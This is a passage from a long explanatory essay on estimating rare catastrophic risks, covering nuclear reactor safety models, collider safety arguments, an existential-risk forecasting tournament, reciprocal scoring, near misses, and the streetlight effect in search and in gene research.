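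Their strongest point is that engineers use these models mainly to find weak spots. Before 1975, regulators worried most about a large pipe suddenly breaking. The Reactor Safety Study found that small leaks could be more dangerous overall, because they were more likely. The NRC Office of the Inspector General notes that the study had singled out the type of accident that happened four years later at Three Mile Island, where a stuck valve let cooling water escape. In the 1990s a French study showed that a reactor could be about as dangerous when shut down as at full power, which led the NRC to study shutdown risks at two American plants.

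Comparing two versions of a plant is also easier than calculating its total risk, because many errors cancel out. In the generator example, an analyst who misjudged the chance of a power cut by a factor of two would still be right about the factor by which a third generator cuts the risk. But leaving out a shared cause, such as a flood, is an error that doesn't cancel. An analyst who assumed the generators fail independently would expect the third one to cut the risk fiftyfold, and might buy it instead of a flood wall.

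Such omissions are common. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models had omitted 30% of the significant near misses at American plants between 2000 and 2010. The ranges that analysts publish around their totals usually reflect only uncertainty about inputs, such as failure rates, and not the chance that the model has left something out. The NRC uses these totals, along with other evidence, to decide whether to approve changes to a plant.

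The comparison supports a narrower conclusion than Raju's. The record rules out an average rate anywhere near 1 in a million for the reactors that produced it. Even if we count only three accidents, the chance of that many at that rate would be less than 1 in a million. The record is also evidence against an average of 1 in 10,000, though how strong depends on which accidents we count. It is strong evidence on Raju's count and weak on the narrowest. The record can't show that the calculated figure for a new design with no operating history is wrong, but it does give us reason to be suspicious of very small calculated figures, because safety engineers have often failed to think of what went wrong.

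### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

How much should that suspicion change the number? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the fact that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*).

A safety report gives only P(*X*|*A*), the chance of catastrophe if the report is right. In their example, this is one in a billion. They put the chance that the argument is flawed at 1 in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed also at 1 in 1,000. The total is

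0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. For more ordinary risks the correction hardly matters, since adding one in a million to a 10% risk changes nothing.

Ord and colleagues think that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers got the scrutiny that leading journals receive, and many flawed papers never need retracting. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, even though a mistake can kill. Neither figure is closely comparable to the chance of a flaw in a physics safety report that many experts have read, but reducing that chance to one in a billion would take a great deal of extra care.

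An argument is sound only if its theory, model and calculation are all good enough, so the chance that it is sound is the product of the chances that each one is. Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, produced an explosion of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy.

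Ord and colleagues are most interested in the case of the particle collider. Some people feared that a collider at Brookhaven, in New York, might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. In 1999 a group of physicists put the chance below 2 in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

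Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom objected that its safety case relied on the Earth's survival so far and ignored the anthropic shadow. If Thomas is right to reject the shadow, the safety case may not have had this flaw. Tegmark and Bostrom's estimate, which allowed for the shadow, was below one in a trillion. Correcting a flaw can therefore make the estimated risk even smaller.

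The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. Physicists offered several arguments when people worried that the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, might make dangerous black holes. They argued that any black holes would evaporate almost at once, and that any that didn't would keep an electric charge. If both claims were wrong, they said, cosmic rays would already have made black holes that destroyed dense stars astronomers can still see.

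In the one-in-a-billion example, if a second, independent argument of the same quality were added, the chance that both are flawed would be one in a million, and the total risk would fall to about two in a billion. But two arguments can share a flaw, just as one flood can disable several generators. If 1% of flaws affected both arguments, perhaps because both relied on the same theory, the total risk would be about 12 in a billion.

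### Does this forbid everything?

Ord and colleagues argue that even if a tiny chance of error can make a catastrophe worth worrying about, people needn't avoid every action. Nobody can prove with certainty that dropping a pencil is safe. But since nobody knows of any way for it to cause a catastrophe, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out.

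This answer works well for pencils but is less helpful for colliders, because someone has proposed a way for a collider to cause the disaster, and the answer doesn't settle how plausible a proposal has to be before the risks stop cancelling out.

Extra uncertainty could raise a risk of one in a billion by much more than it could lower it, because the risk can fall by at most one in a billion. Most other estimates could move as easily in either direction. Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take the report's figure at face value, the remaining 10% is enough to raise the estimate to about one in 10 million.

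The hardest number to defend is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. "Probing the Improbable" gives a hypothetical example for the Large Hadron Collider, in which society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The experiment would then be acceptable only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below 0.15%, which the paper describes as a bold assumption to make without further argument.

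That seems too strict. Someone who finds a mistake in a proof that something is safe should usually go back to what they believed before reading it, because the mistake is not evidence of danger. For a speculative disaster, that earlier estimate might reasonably be far below 0.15%. The formula is still correct, but its answer can be little better than a guess about this number.

For reactors, the accident record can be used to estimate the risk if a safety calculation is wrong. The EPR's calculated rate is 1 in 1.4 million. If there is a 1% chance that this calculation is badly flawed, and the reactor would then be no safer than the historical average of 1 in 1,900, the overall rate is about 1 in 170,000, roughly eight times the calculated figure. Siu and colleagues would object that even a badly analysed modern reactor is probably safer than the old average, and they may well be right. Under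 the same assumptions, adding enough backup systems to cut the calculated rate to 1 in 100 million would improve the overall rate only to about 1 in 190,000. To get it much lower, the designers would have to reduce the chance that the calculation is wrong, for example by having an independent team repeat it or by checking the same model's predictions about smaller, more common failures.

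## Can questions that resolve soon stand in for the catastrophe itself?

Engineers can check a reactor model by testing its predictions about pumps and valves. People who forecast wars or pandemics often have no such model, but they can answer smaller questions that resolve within a few years. If their scores on these proxy questions showed who had good judgement, we would know whose forecasts of a catastrophe to trust.

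For this to work, the scores have to reflect skill more than luck. That skill has to carry over from events two years away to events eighty years away, and from chances of 30% to chances of one in a thousand. People who disagree about the catastrophe also have to disagree about the proxy questions. If an optimist and a pessimist both give some event next year a 40% chance, they will get the same score on it whatever happens.

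### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of the idea so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record on short-term questions. The rest were experts, mostly on particular dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

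Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked on them in teams, and finally saw other teams' forecasts and arguments and could revise their own. They typically spent dozens of hours on this, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions resolving in 2024 and 2030, and for arguments that teammates found useful. For questions about later dates, they rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts.

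A catastrophe meant more than 10% of the world's people dying within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The table gives median estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, including the discussion below it, and from a summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute. The experts in the AI and nuclear war rows are specialists in each row's field.

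| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Four months of argument changed few minds. The superforecasters' estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' fell from 6% to 3%, which was still about eight times the superforecasters' figure. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that in some exchanges an expert would cite a book by Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that this was only one philosopher's opinion.

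Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk. Three superforecasters declined to take part, telling Karger that they thought the experts were just wrong.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* found surprisingly few earlier studies comparing the two groups, and in the best of them forecasters and health professionals performed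 similarly.

Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the third percentile. But individual participants failed to beat two rules that require no judgement, which are to predict no change and to predict that the current trend will continue. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

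Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Four of the questions were about AI models' scores on three tests and whether AI would achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave what happened an average chance of 9.7%, and experts gave it 24.6%.

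Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so they did better on AI and worse on climate technology. A different mix of questions could have put either group ahead.

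Participants' accuracy was also not clearly related to their views on long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So far, the scores give almost no reason to prefer the 0.38% estimate to the 3% one.

### How much could 38 questions show?

Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and each such outcome slightly favours the participant who gave the event the lowest chance. Suppose one participant gives each of 20 unrelated events a 1% chance and another gives each 5%. If none happens, the record favours the first participant by only 2.3 to 1, and if exactly one happens, it favours the second by the same ratio.

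Such questions also reward people who habitually give low numbers. These people will probably give a low chance of extinction too, so in a quiet period sceptics about catastrophe can seem more skilled than they are. The surprises about AI favoured people who expected rapid change, so the two effects may have partly cancelled out.

Those surprises are weaker evidence than they look. If the four AI results were independent, they would favour the experts' median forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But AI was improving faster than expected, which probably explains most of each result. If the four results amount to a single surprise, they favour the experts by roughly 2 or 4 to 1.

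Luck matters even in long contests. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) found that 100 questions are not enough to show reliably who is more accurate in the long run. If the true chance is 50% on all 100 questions, a perfect forecaster says 50% every time. A poor forecaster who says 30% or 70% at random still has a 1.8% chance of getting a better Brier score, so about five out of 300 such forecasters should beat the perfect one. Most real questions are easier to tell apart than these, and superforecasters as a group have stayed accurate over hundreds of questions, but 38 questions is still a small number.

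A noisy measure of accuracy can make a real relationship look weaker than it is. Suppose lasting forecasting skill and views on extinction have a true correlation of 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in accuracy scores reflects that skill. The expected correlation between scores and views would then be 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, about the smallest that would be statistically significant with 169 people. The tournament results therefore rule out a strong link between measured accuracy and beliefs about risk, but they don't rule out a moderate link between skill and those beliefs.

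More questions of the same kind might not help much, because people who disagreed about the long run mostly agreed about the short run. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they run little risk of being embarrassed by a bad score. That may be right, but the pattern also fits an honest disagreement about later events, since exponential growth is hard to tell from a flat line near the start, as Karger told 80,000 Hours.

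### Looking for questions that would change minds

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried to find better proxy questions by bringing together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asking them to look for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds. According to its summary, the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptical group gave 0.12%.

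In interview highlights (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said that the best question would be expected to close only about one percentage point of an initial gap of about 25 points. One question was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A "yes" would have raised the sceptics' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, but they thought a "yes" was only about 1% likely.

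The two groups disagreed more about when AI would become dangerous than about whether it would. The concerned group put the chance of a set of very bad outcomes, including extinction, at 40% over the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics put it at 30%. If most of the disagreement is about timing, questions that resolve by 2030 can settle it only if the trouble starts by then.

Faster AI progress wouldn't settle the argument either. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI able to do all human work would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, while the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times higher.

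The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. Superforecasters and experts both expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by then, so that question won't show which group forecasts better. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1. But it would be evidence about the speed of AI progress, which is only part of what the two groups disagree about.

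### Paying people to predict each other

*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) identifies the problems of "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies", and recommends also scoring people on how well they predict other people's judgements. The main method is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues describe in detail in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). An organiser divides forecasters with strong records into two groups and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median.

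The idea is that people who can't see the other group's answers, but know its members are skilled and trying hard, should expect those answers to be close to the truth. To predict the answers, they have to work out the truth themselves.

People rewarded for matching each other's answers can win without doing any research. In an example from the paper, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They might all do serious research and answer 500 million, all copy 100 million from a quick web search, or all write zero. In each case, nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that at least one of them will do the research, and expects research to lead to the same answer, the others have a reason to do it too.

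The paper also has a mathematical model. Let θ be the truth, *m* the average of the other forecasts, α how much a forecaster cares about being right, and π the size of the prize. If the penalties grow with the square of the error, the forecaster's best answer is

*f* = (α E[θ] + π E[*m*]) / (α + π),

where E means the forecaster's expectation. In the model, everyone gets independent, unbiased information, so both expectations are the same and the best answer is the honest one.

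Suppose instead that a forecaster thinks everyone else's answer is too high by an amount *b*. The forecaster's best answer is then too high by π*b*/(α + π). If the prize matters nine times as much as the truth, that answer includes 90% of what the forecaster believes to be an error, and a larger prize increases that share.

Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong track records are unlikely to share a large bias. This argument is reasonable for forecasts of elections and oil prices, but nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction.

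They tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten questions in early June 2021 on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and share prices at the end of the month. One group competed for prizes based on an accuracy score. A second competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and a third could win prizes only by lottery. The table shows each group's median error, on a scale where more negative numbers are better.

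| Basis for prizes | Error of central forecast | Error across the whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

On central forecasts, reciprocal scoring worked as well as paying for accuracy (*p* = 0.40). Across the whole range, including each person's 5% and 95% points, it did somewhat worse (*p* = 0.03), which is a little worrying for anyone who wants to use it on extremes. The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder than a lottery does, but it used questions that resolved within a month, and the panel members had proved their skill on short-term questions.

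In the 2022 tournament, people with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The best-scoring fifth of AI experts, which was only five people, put it at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

Superforecasters' better reciprocal scores don't establish that the lower estimates are more accurate. Hadshar points out that superforecasters beat experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so they may know what their friends think.

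People also tend to assume that others agree with them. In their tournament paper, Karger and colleagues found that those most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. Anyone who assumes agreement will score well if their own view is close to the median, whether or not the median is right. So although reciprocal scores are useful for getting people to work hard on a question, they are weak evidence about who is right.

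### Near misses

Near misses, also called precursors, are events that go part of the way towards an accident. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach pilots at other airlines. Since 1976, the United States has run a confidential system through which pilots and air traffic controllers can report such incidents.

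Near misses are much more common than accidents, so one might hope to use them to estimate the chance of an accident. The rate of accidents is the rate of near misses multiplied by the chance that a near miss becomes an accident. Suppose there are *n* near misses in *T* years and no accidents. The rate of near misses is then about *n*/*T*. By the rule of three, the chance that one becomes an accident could be as high as about 3/*n*. The accident rate could therefore be as high as

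(*n*/*T*) × (3/*n*) = 3/*T*,

which is the same limit one would get from *T* years without an accident and no record of near misses at all. Every extra near miss shows that the danger arises more often, but also that people escape it more often. To learn more than that, we need another source of information about the last step.

Nuclear engineers get this information from failure rates. Suppose the plant in the earlier example loses outside power and one of its two backup generators fails. If the other has its usual 2% chance of failing, and there is a 10% chance that nobody restores power in time, the chance of core damage is 0.2%. Over 10,000 reactor-years, such plants would have about 20 incidents of this kind, but on average only 0.02 core-damage accidents by this route. The NRC has a programme that analyses real incidents in a similar way.

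The answer still depends on the risk model. If 5% of generator failures have a cause that disables both generators, the chance that one fails rises to 6.8% when the other has failed. The same incident would have a 0.7% chance of leading to core damage, more than three times the first figure.

Near misses are better at revealing what a model has left out. They exposed the gaps that Wheatley and colleagues reported in the NRC's models, so engineers could fill them without waiting for a meltdown.

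People can also take false comfort from a near miss. Foam had hit the space shuttle on many flights before a piece fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003. The shuttle had returned safely after the earlier strikes, so managers came to treat the foam as a maintenance problem. Counting reports of near misses can also mislead, because a rise may only mean that people have become more willing to report mistakes.

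Nobody can test the last step, from a close call to nuclear war, so two people can study the close calls that Sagan found and reach very different estimates of the risk.

### Asking about one in a million

All these methods assume that people can express a very small chance as a number. The superforecasters in the tournament put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million. It is unclear whether they could tell that chance apart from one in 10,000.

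The way a question is asked can greatly change the public's answers. The institute asked several hundred people online for the chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. It then showed the same people eight or ten examples of unlikely events with their probabilities, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The median fell by a factor of 750,000, to one in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to one in 30 million.

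The lower figures aren't necessarily better. When the Forecasting Research Institute removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number left. They may have meant only that the risk was very small. The second survey also asked for odds instead of percentages, and people discussing the institute's announcement disagreed about which change mattered more. An institute employee expected the effect to be weaker among experts and superforecasters, but the institute had not yet tested either group when Karger spoke to 80,000 Hours in 2024.

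Forecasts of rare catastrophes may be too high or too low. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* says that people tend to overestimate the chances of rare events and to avoid numbers close to 0 or 1. Near zero, there is also much more room to be too high than too low. If 90 people say one in a million and ten say 1%, the average is about 0.1%, a thousand times the median. The median, which the tournament used, protects against a few careless answers but not against a mistake that most people make. Forecasts can also be too low because people dismiss a danger too quickly when they have never seen it happen.

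*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) quotes a warning by Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock that no one had worked out how to test probabilities below 1% in a forecasting tournament, or would live long enough to run such a tournament. One way around this is to ask about events that are rare for any one person but happen to somebody every year. A person's chance of dying from a wasp sting is tiny, but a large country has enough of these deaths to measure it.

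Karger tried this on the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, who first guessed that an American had less than a one-in-a-million chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez changed the guess to 1 in 70,000. In this case the example raised the estimate and brought it closer to the right answer, which was around 1 in 50,000.

The Forecasting Research Institute has been running a larger experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others, but Karger warned that this might not hold up. In its 2025 account of the tournament's accuracy, the institute still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as forthcoming work.

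Even a good result might not carry over to human extinction, because there are yearly statistics on lightning and none on extinction. Karger suggests moving gradually toward questions where past data help less, for example by asking for the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now. Past records are still relevant to that question, but less so, because technology may change the risk. If one way of asking kept working as the records became less relevant, that would be some reason to use it where there are no records.

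## How strong is the evidence for the lamp-post effect?

Testing forecasters on deaths by lightning because the records are good is an example of the lamp-post effect, which means searching where it is easiest to look. That can be sensible, and mathematicians who study searches have worked out when to stop searching the easiest place.

### When to leave the lamp

Suppose a man has lost his keys, with a 10% chance that they are under the lamp and a 90% chance that they are in the dark part of the street. One look in the right place has a 90% chance of finding them under the lamp, but only a 5% chance in the dark. His first look therefore has a 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 chance of success under the lamp and a 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 chance in the dark. If both looks take the same time, he should start under the lamp.

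If he finds nothing there, the chance that the keys are under the lamp falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.011.

A second look under the lamp now has only a 1.0% chance of finding the keys, while a look in the dark has a 4.9% chance. He should look in the dark 32 times before trying the lamp again. Ten looks give him a 42% chance of finding the keys if he spends one under the lamp and nine in the dark, compared with 10% if he spends them all under the lamp.

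The general rule is always to search the place with the highest value of

*pq*/*t*,

where *p* is the current chance that the keys are there, *q* is the chance of seeing them if they are, and *t* is the time a look takes. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, credits it to Blackwell and, independently, to Black in 1965. To see why it works, suppose a searcher plans two looks in different places. The first has a chance *A* of finding the keys and takes time *s*, and the second has a chance *B* and takes time *t*. Swapping them delays success by *t* if the keys are in the first place and brings it forward by *s* if they are in the second. The original order is therefore better if *At* is greater than *Bs*, which is the same as *A*/*s* being greater than *B*/*t*. In the example, once the first look has failed, the dark is the better choice unless a look there takes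 more than five times as long.

The rule relies on the searcher's own beliefs. As *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) explains, the best plan maximises the searcher's estimate of the chance of success, which may differ from the true chance. But in good light, a searcher can quickly correct a mistaken belief. Even a man who is 99% sure that his keys are under the lamp should give up looking there after four failed looks. A mistaken belief is therefore a poor explanation for why researchers stay under the lamp for decades, and a better one may be that they keep finding something else there.

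### A find that stops the search

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) presents an economic model in which perfectly rational people stop exploring because they know of something fairly good. Each person chooses a project in each of two rounds. A project's value is low, medium or high, and nobody knows which until someone tries it. Everyone learns the results of the first round, and in the second anyone can copy the best project and earn its full value.

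One of the paper's examples has five people and five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth nothing, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. With no information, each person tries a different project in the first round, and all five switch to the best one in the second. They earn an average of 14.6 each over the two rounds.

Now suppose everyone knows from the start that a particular project is worth 6. Choosing it twice earns 12. Someone who tries an unknown project first can expect 3.6 in the first round. In the second, they have a 20% chance of getting 15 and otherwise choose the project worth 6, so their expected total is 3.6 + 7.8 = 11.4. Exploring lowers their expected total by 0.6, so nobody explores and everyone ends up with 12.

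But each explorer would have a 20% chance of finding a project worth 9 more to each of the other four people, an expected benefit of 7.2 to the four in total. This is free riding, because everyone would gain from the information but nobody wants to do the exploring that produces it. The knowledge itself does no harm, since the five would average 15.4 if one person took the known project and the other four agreed to try the rest.

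If the chance of a medium project stays at 10%, the lamp-post effect appears only when the chance of a high-value project is between about 14% and 22.5%. Above that range, exploring is the better choice for the individual. Below it, high-value projects are so rare that the group does better with the information than without it.

To test the model, Hoelzemann and colleagues ran an online experiment through a laboratory in Vienna in December 2024. In the main part, 120 people played 480 games in groups of five. Each game had five mountains, and each mountain hid a topaz (60% of the time), a ruby (20%) or a diamond (20%). A ruby was worth about half as much as a diamond. In some games, everyone could see from the start what one mountain hid.

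| Gem revealed at the start | Earnings, as a share of the maximum | Share of unknown mountains explored | Found a diamond, if there was one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 83% | 100% |
| Topaz | 75% | 89% | 100% |
| Ruby | 68% | 45% | 46% |
| Diamond | 99% | 3% | 100% |

After adjusting for differences between sessions and games, the researchers found that revealing a ruby lowered group earnings by about 5% and the chance of finding a diamond by 56 percentage points. Groups that knew about a ruby earned more than other groups in the first round, but fell behind by a larger amount in the second. In a longer game, the loss could have grown with every round in which nobody explored.

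People explored much more than the model predicts. Nearly half of the groups that knew about a ruby found a diamond, when the model predicts that none would. More risk-averse players were also more likely to take the ruby, which suggests that caution mattered as well as free riding. Since everyone played in groups, the experiment can't show how much each factor contributed.

Competition weakened the effect. When only the first three people to choose a mountain could earn anything from it, revealing a ruby reduced the chance of finding a diamond by about 24 percentage points, though this result was only weakly significant. The effect disappeared when only the first person could earn anything, as one would expect, since five players then had good reason to spread out over five mountains.

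### Do early finds delay medical discoveries?

Something similar may have happened in the search for the cause of Tangier disease, a rare condition that leaves people with very little HDL cholesterol. In 1982 a study found a moderate link to a gene called APOA1. Researchers concentrated on that gene and didn't find the one responsible, ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, an inherited bowel disease, produced only weak leads, so researchers searched more widely and found the cause in 1991. The two diseases had a similar number of publications.

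Because two diseases are weak evidence, Hoelzemann and colleagues then used DisGeNET, a database that scores the evidence linking genes to diseases. They counted a link as medium if its score was between the 60th and 90th percentiles, and as a breakthrough if it was above the 90th. They then compared diseases whose best link before 2000 was medium with diseases that had only weak links.

According to the paper's abstract, a medium lead made a breakthrough 16 percentage points less likely. The introduction reports an average delay of 2.8 years and a sample of 3,864 diseases. But the revised paper's main results, which cover 4,760 diseases, show smaller effects. The larger effects match those from a check that used only diseases with more than 25 publications.

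| Version of the analysis | Fall in the chance of a breakthrough | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Main results | 10.5 points | 1.7 years |
| Diseases with more than 25 publications | 16.2 points | 2.8 years |
| Diseases with more than 5 publications | 4.3 points (not significant) | 0.9 years |
| Early leads found before 1995, not 2000 | 2.4 points (not significant) | 0.6 years (not significant) |
| Breakthrough means the top 5% of scores, not the top 10% | 2.3 points (not significant) | 0.6 years (not significant) |

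All the estimates are in the same direction, but their size depends heavily on the cutoffs the researchers chose. The evidence that research narrowed is more consistent. After a medium discovery, the number of new genes explored per paper fell by 24% of its average, with no sign of a decline beforehand.

Some diseases may have no gene that would count as a breakthrough, and for those a medium lead can't have delayed a breakthrough by narrowing the search. When Hoelzemann and colleagues looked only at diseases that had a breakthrough by 2019, the delay shrank to about nine months and was no longer statistically significant. This check probably understates the effect, because it leaves out diseases whose breakthrough gene researchers haven't found yet.

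Diseases with medium leads may also differ from the others in ways that make breakthroughs harder. To address this, the researchers used an instrumental variable, something that affects the early leads but should have no other connection with later breakthroughs. Many human genes have a counterpart in laboratory mice, which makes them cheaper to study, and scientists tend to get to them about 2.6 years earlier. For each disease, the researchers calculated what share of these genes had a medium link to it. If the share is high, scientists who start with these genes are more likely to find a medium link early. The share was 7 out of 27 for Tangier disease and 2 out of 23 for Gardner syndrome.

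This method gave a much larger effect, a fall of 60 percentage points in the chance of a breakthrough and a delay of 16 years. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because the comparison group now includes diseases that had a breakthrough before 2000. The instrument also has a weakness, because if more of a disease's convenient genes are medium, fewer of them can be breakthroughs. A high share of medium genes could therefore make a breakthrough less likely even if no one was distracted. DisGeNET also gives genes extra points for evidence from mice and for the number of papers about them, so its scores partly reflect where scientists have already looked. The simpler comparison is probably the better guide, even though it is sensitive to definitions.

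The field evidence on competition is weaker than the laboratory evidence. Among the quarter of diseases with the fewest lead scientists, a medium lead reduced the chance of a breakthrough by 16.5 points. Among the quarter with the most, the estimate was 4.4 points, plus or minus about 30, which is too imprecise to tell whether competition removed the effect or made no difference.

### Why scientists neglect so many genes

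Scientists study some genes and not others partly because of early finds, but also because some genes are easier to study. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) used the physical, chemical and biological features of human genes to predict how many papers had been published on each one. They first used 15 features that scientists had suspected of making genes easier or harder to study by traditional methods, such as the gene's length and how much of its protein cells make. The rank correlation between predicted and actual numbers was 0.61. Adding research on the matching genes in other species to a fuller model raised the correlation to 0.87.

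Ease of study predicted funding better than medical relevance did. A model based on the genes' features and the dates of research on other species predicted spending by the US National Institutes of Health with a correlation of 0.70. A model based only on more than 3,000 facts about links to disease had a correlation of 0.43, and adding those facts to the first model raised its correlation only to 0.73.

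Some of this concentration is justified. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show genetic signs of importance. But the gap in attention was much larger than that, and it has lasted. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Research makes a gene easier to study, because scientists develop tools for it. Stoeger told The New York Times (2018) that people working on familiar genes have a head start over those who must make their tools first.

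Career incentives may also push scientists towards familiar genes. Stoeger and colleagues found that junior researchers who published on the least-studied fifth of genes were less likely to later lead their own research. Grants meant for exploration didn't correct the imbalance, since half of the publications they supported were still about just 5% of genes. Luís Amaral, one of Stoeger's colleagues, told the newspaper that "all the rewards are set up" for studying what others have already studied well.

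*Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024), a later study by some of the same researchers, complicates that explanation. It covers experiments that test thousands of genes at once, which should detect little-known genes as well as familiar ones. In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes showed a significant change in at least one experiment, but the titles and abstracts mentioned only 161 of them. Limited space in abstracts can explain why so few genes were mentioned, but not why those 161 were much better known than the rest. The experiments had detected neglected genes, and the scientists had left them out of the titles and abstracts.

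Fear of being ignored would be a poor reason to leave out less-studied genes. Since 2001, papers on these genes have tended to get more citations, although Richardson and colleagues found no clear gain or loss for the large-scale experiments. Working on these genes could still hurt a young scientist's career, because someone who has to spend years developing tools may publish fewer papers, even if those papers are well cited. Neither study tests this explanation.

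Habit and attention are plausible causes, but cost may still matter when scientists write up their results. Of the yes-or-no factors that Richardson and colleagues examined, the most informative was whether a catalogue offered a plasmid, a ready-made piece of DNA, for working with the gene. Scientists may prefer to highlight genes they can study further.

The remedy depends on the cause. Cheaper tools help if understudied genes are expensive to study, and rewards for exploration help if researchers are all waiting for someone else to go first. Neither does much when a gene is already in the results but nobody thinks to mention it. Richardson and colleagues therefore built a program that highlights the neglected genes in a list of results.

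### Which countries get studied

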